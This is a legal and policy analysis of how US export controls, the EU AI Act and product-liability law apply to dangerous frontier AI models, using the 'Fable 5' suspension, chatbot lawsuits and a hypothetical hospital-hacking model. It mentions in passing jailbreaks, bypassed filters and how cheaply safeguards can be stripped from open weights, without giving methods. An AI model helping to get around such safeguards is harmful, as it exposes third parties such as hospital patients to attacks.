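Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm behind Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

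- a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The regulation is an awkward basis for an order that covered every country. Commerce could answer that a ban limited to the listed countries wouldn't work, because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account from somewhere else. But the same officer could also pose as an American, and the order didn't apply to Americans.

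### Is a model's answer an export?

Export law can apply even if nothing leaves the country. If a company in Seattle gives controlled technical information to a Canadian engineer in the next room, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose. The deemed export rule is how Lutnick could restrict people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

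A deemed export requires that somebody release controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control, and they fit these requirements to different degrees.

| What the government controls | Whom this reaches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can access them, and anyone who receives a copy | Users of a hosted model never receive the weights |
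| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | The letter didn't single out any outputs |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce has long treated the use of cloud software as outside export law |

The case against treating use of a model as an export is fairly strong. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code.

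Commerce could argue that repeated access amounts to a release, because a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train an imitation. The Harvard essay counters with the comparison that people can sometimes, with a lot of effort, work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. The argument about imitation also has little to do with Amazon's report, which concerned hacking.

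The government seems to have a more promising argument if it focuses on the model's outputs. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use certain items, and working attack code might qualify. But this argument would justify blocking attack code, and a total ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block it reliably. The legal argument therefore depends on how serious the bypass was, which is a disputed technical question.

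No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. On 15 November BIS (2026) announced a public rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. The rule concerns people who rent computing power, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answer is an export.

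### From one letter to a licensing system

The department issued the June letter quickly, which is valuable in an emergency, but hardly anybody outside the department could check the reasoning. Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the order, and whether other public models had the same abilities. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) also asks whether the department had followed the statute's process, which involves other agencies and public notice, before it identified the models as an emerging technology.

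Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave a partial answer at a hearing in July, when he testified that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). That may be right about letters in general, but it doesn't address the statute's separate process for emerging technologies. Kessler also said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, and that CAISI is the part of Commerce that assesses models. The department would help its case by publishing what CAISI had concluded before 12 June.

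Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that the withdrawal letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no right to a hearing or an appeal. The firm represented Legion, so it isn't neutral, but a developer would struggle to plan around terms this vague.

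An executive order of 2 June described the government's review of new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that after what happened to Anthropic, the review is voluntary in name only. Kessler gave this view some support when he told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's process.

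The administration finished the details of the review in August but kept them secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that in October outsiders still didn't know which models the review covers or whether developers may also share those models with foreign governments. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, worries that a president could use the system to reward allies and punish critics. That worry is plausible, since the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over military uses of its models. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) reports that a White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

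The two sides disagree less than they appear to. On the day of the order, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Kahn that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair legal process. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. A sensible version would also give the developer the evidence within hours and make the order lapse after a week or two unless officials justified renewing it. Such an order could still come fast enough to stop an attack in progress.

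Export controls do much less about open weights. Khawam (2026) says in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, these controls work only at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department could order an American company to stop offering a model's weights, but even that might fail in court, because export law largely exempts information that is already public. Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is also unclear whether the US Constitution protects weights as speech. And such an order wouldn't make a Chinese developer like Z.ai take down GLM-5.3.

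### The European Commission's powers

The European Union regulates AI through a dedicated law, the AI Act. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that developers of the most advanced models have had to comply with the Act since 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later. The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a small laboratory with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it.

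European Commission's *Article 93*, an online copy of the central provision, lists what the Commission may ask a developer to do:

- comply with its ordinary duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if the Commission's tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger on a European scale;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The text uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Before making a request, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue". If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with settlements in competition cases. Anthropic's June promises to the US government served a similar purpose, but parts of them remain secret and the only stated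 sanction is another licence requirement.

The European process is fairer to the developer and probably slower. The European Commission has adopted a regulation on how it tests models and chooses independent experts, and following those procedures takes time. The AI Office is also short of staff. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* puts its regulation and compliance team at 34 people and its safety team at 38. The office seems unlikely to pull a model within hours of a phone call. That slowness would have been an advantage for Fable 5, since the public evidence pointed to a minor flaw, but it could be a serious weakness during a real attack.

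The EU AI Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the European market before 2 August 2025. This later deadline applies to GPT-4o, released in 2024, but not to Fable 5 or GLM-5.3. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The Act still applies to developers who give their models away, because the European Commission treats anyone who develops a model and places it on the market as its provider, whether or not users pay.

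These duties mostly do not apply to people who make derivatives. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less. The Commission could order the original developer to stop distributing the weights, but a person who published a version without the safeguards would therefore have no duties as a provider under this part of the Act.

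### Who pays for a shutdown

None of these powers provides compensation. A customer that lost Fable 5 in June had to rely on its contract, and most contracts didn't cover such a suspension. Spencer Fane observes that the suspension was too long for the credits that cloud companies give for brief outages and perhaps too short to justify ending the contract. It advises customers to agree in advance how quickly the supplier must provide another model and when fees stop.

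A person injured with the model's help usually has no contract with the developer, and so has to sue under tort law, which covers wrongful harm.

### Negligence, defects and duties after a sale

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a way to think about what is reasonable. A precaution is required if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

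B < P × L

Suppose a temporary filter would cost a developer $300,000 in lost business, and a serious attack would do $50 million in damage. Before anyone finds a jailbreak, the developer might reasonably put the chance of such an attack over the next few weeks at 0.1%. The expected loss is then $50,000, less than the cost of the filter, so the developer needn't install it. Once its engineers have confirmed a working jailbreak, the chance might be 2% and the expected loss $1 million, so leaving the filter off now looks careless even though the model hasn't changed.

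Product liability concerns the product more than the company's conduct. In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts usually judge this as of the date of sale, which suits a car better than a hosted model, because a developer supplies a hosted model every day. An injured person could therefore argue that each day's version should be judged by what the developer knew that day.

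The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that courts may follow or ignore, describes two of the duties that arise only after a sale.

| Claim | What the injured person must show | What changes when the developer learns of a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct that caused the harm | More precautions become reasonable |
| Design defect | A safer reasonable design was available at the time of supply | Little for copies already supplied; more for later ones |
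| Post-sale duty to warn | The company knew or should have known of a substantial risk, could identify people unaware of it, and could reach them with a useful warning at reasonable cost | The duty may begin |
| Post-sale duty to recall | A government order specifically required a recall, or the company began one voluntarily, and it then acted carelessly | Usually nothing by itself |

The recall rule gives companies an incentive not to withdraw a model voluntarily. A developer that knows about a hazard and leaves the model running may have no duty to recall it, but one that starts a voluntary withdrawal and forgets one cloud service may be liable for the mistake. In California, however, where many AI developers are based, a jury can find a company negligent for not recalling a product even without a government order.

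The June letter also may not have been a recall order in this sense. Lutnick required a licence for foreign users, and Anthropic complied by shutting off access for all users.

### Chatbots as products in American courts

An injured person can sue under product liability law only if the model is a product. American courts have often refused to treat information as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a guide to wild mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book weren't a product under that law, so the publisher was not strictly liable. A developer can make a similar argument about a model's answers.

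*Garcia v. Character Technologies* led to an early ruling on liability for chatbots. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply involved with characters on the Character.AI app, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed claims against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component. She wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

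The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

*Raine v. OpenAI* bears more directly on known hazards. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. His parents sued in a California state court that August for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its protections. The case and several similar ones were still pending in early 2026.

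If the parents prove the allegation about flagged messages, it would matter a great deal for negligence, because OpenAI's monitoring would have detected the danger and the company would have failed to respond adequately. OpenAI's defence raises a question that applies to every jailbreak, which is whether a company is liable when people get around its safeguards despite being forbidden to. Companies know that many people will try, and American courts often expect manufacturers to allow for misuse they can foresee.

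Neither case involved someone using a model to attack another person. A court that treats a chatbot as a product when its own user is harmed might still decide that a criminal's choices, not the chatbot's design, caused a third person's injury.

### The new European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The injured person doesn't need to show that the maker was careless, only that a defective product caused the damage. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter for a model that encourages dangerous decisions. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital would have to sue for its own losses under some other law.

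Under the directive, the maker also remains responsible after release while the product is under its control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. It can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared later if the cause was an update it supplied or a safety update it failed to supply. The maker still has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence ends, at the latest, when someone finds the hazard. A developer of a hosted model therefore has a strong reason to patch quickly.

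Several rules make claims easier to prove. A judge can order the company to disclose evidence once the claimant presents a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Free and open-source software is exempt if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby would qualify. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service probably wouldn't, although courts will have to decide what counts as commercial. If a business builds exempt software into a commercial product, the business is liable for defects in that software.

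The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is its most important limit for models already on the market. Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 came out months earlier, so claims about them will mostly fall under the old directive from 1985, which was written for physical goods. Lawyers have never fully settled whether software counts as a product under it. Courts applying the old directive also assess a product as of the time its maker put it into circulation, which leaves little room for a duty to update. An injured person may have to rely on national negligence law instead, and in 2025 the Commission dropped a proposal that would have made negligence claims about AI easier to prove.

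A later change can bring an old model under the new rules, but only if it is substantial, meaning roughly that it alters the model's purpose or performance in an unforeseen way and increases the risk. A better classifier normally reduces the risk, so adding one to an old model probably doesn't bring it under the new rules. This is good in one respect, because developers might otherwise hesitate to patch. Someone who first subscribes to Fable 5 in 2027 might argue that the developer supplied a new product that day, just as a shop does when it sells another toaster of an old design. That argument is harder to make for a service that everyone shares, and no court has ruled on it.

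The gap should close fairly quickly for hosted models, because customers move to new versions and developers retire the old ones. But open weights released before the deadline can stay in use for as long as people want them.

### One hazard and two injuries

Suppose a company sells a model called Kestrel as a hosted service and has also published its weights. On day 0 the company confirms that Kestrel can break into hospital networks when prompted in a certain way. On day 18 it installs a retrained classifier on the hosted service.

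On day 5 a criminal uses the technique on the hosted model and shuts down a hospital's computers. A patient is treated too late and suffers a lasting injury. On day 40 another criminal attacks a second hospital with a derivative of Kestrel whose safeguards a stranger had removed, and another patient is injured. The criminals are liable in both cases, but the patients will probably never find them or recover money from them. The table shows who else might be liable.

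| Regime | Day 5, hosted model | Day 40, stripped derivative |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce can order a suspension; the patient gets nothing | Commerce may be able to stop new downloads from an American developer |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can require a fix and may fine the developer; the patient gets nothing | The Commission can act against the original developer, but probably not the person who stripped the model |
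| US negligence | The developer, if it did too little in the first five days | The developer, if publishing the weights was careless; perhaps the person who stripped them |
| US product liability | The developer, if the court accepts that Kestrel is a product with a defective design | The developer will say that somebody else changed the product |
| US post-sale duties | A warning might have helped a hospital the developer could identify as a likely target | No practical way to recall the weights; a warning reaches few of the right people |
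| EU directive of 1985 | Unclear, because software may not count as a product | Unclear for the same reason, and the developer will say the defect arose later |
| New EU directive | The developer, without proof of carelessness | Anyone who supplied the derivative commercially; perhaps the original developer |

The day 5 patient has a real chance of winning an American negligence case. The argument would be about what the company did between days 0 and 5. Whether the company could have installed a crude filter on day 1 or limited the feature to verified users matters more than the 18 days it took to retrain the classifier. The patient would need the company's internal records to find out, and American courts can order the company to hand them over.

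The claim can still fail if the evidence is deleted too soon. If the company keeps traffic for 30 days, as Anthropic does, it would ordinarily delete the attacker's prompts on day 35. It must preserve them once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but it may not know about the attack, and the hospital may need months to learn that the criminal used Kestrel. The patient also has to show that the attack affected the treatment, which is a medical question.

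The company would then argue that the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. A severity rating of CJS-0 would be useful evidence for this. Courts may not accept the argument, since the attacker did use Kestrel. But the argument would still give the company another reason to keep the rating low.

If the new EU directive applied to Kestrel, the patient wouldn't have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and could argue instead that people are entitled to expect a hosted model not to attack hospitals. The criminal's involvement wouldn't reduce the developer's liability to the patient. The hard part would be proving the model defective, because a model whose classifier stops 99% of attacks may be as safe as anyone can reasonably expect.

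Proof is much harder for the day 40 patient. A private copy sends no logs to the developer, so the developer has no records of its use for a court to order disclosed, and investigators may never learn which model the criminal used. Even if they identify the derivative, its maker may be anonymous. Under the new directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially is liable as its manufacturer, but a hobbyist who gives the derivative away probably isn't.

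That leaves the original developer, which published the weights before day 0. The patch on day 18 couldn't fix copies people already had, so the patient would struggle to blame the company for not fixing them. A better argument is that the developer should have tested a version with the safeguards stripped before release, because stripping them is cheap and common and the developer could foresee it. If it ran that test and published anyway, the results would be the patient's best evidence. If it never ran the test, the patient has to show that a careful developer would have run it.

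### Whether liability speeds up fixes

The lawsuits over chatbots suggest that the threat of liability can lead companies to change their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued. Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters that November, while the Garcia case was still pending. Public anger and pressure from regulators probably also contributed.

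Compensation comes slowly. Megan Garcia's settlement came nearly two years after her son's death. When a hazard is discovered, a developer that suspends its model loses revenue immediately, but it may not have to pay compensation for years, if at all. Liability can't speed up the company's response in the first few days unless the company has already planned for them.

The main objection to liability is that it may discourage companies from looking for flaws. A confirmed finding raises the standard of care, may start a duty to warn, and leaves documents that an opposing lawyer can use. The law reduces this incentive in two ways. A company can be liable in negligence for a flaw it should have known about, so ignorance is no excuse if a careful competitor would have tested for it. And under the new EU directive, a company that didn't look for a flaw is as liable as one that found it and did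 nothing.

American evidence law also protects companies that fix their products. In federal courts, an injured person generally can't use a later repair to prove that the product was defective or the company negligent. The day 5 patient therefore couldn't use the day 18 patch as an admission of fault. Protection is weaker in California's state courts, which allow such evidence in strict product liability cases. The EU directive, by contrast, lets courts consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective. A company could fear that voluntarily suspending a model will later count against it.

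Lawmakers could remove much of this fear without giving up liability. US aviation authorities waive penalties for many pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer from punitive damages, which courts add to punish bad conduct, but only if the developer tested its model, told regulators about a serious finding and took interim measures within a fixed time. Injured people would still get compensation.

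Liability also puts the most pressure on companies that host their own models, keep logs and have money, while a developer of open weights is harder to connect to any particular injury. If hosted services became much more expensive as a result, some customers would move to models that nobody can patch. The damages from a large enough disaster would exceed any company's ability to pay, and a small laboratory might go bankrupt after a single judgment. Compulsory insurance could help, provided insurers charged less to developers that test thoroughly and patch quickly. For models whose dangers are easy to foresee but impossible to correct after release, requiring outside tests beforehand makes more sense than relying on lawsuits afterwards.
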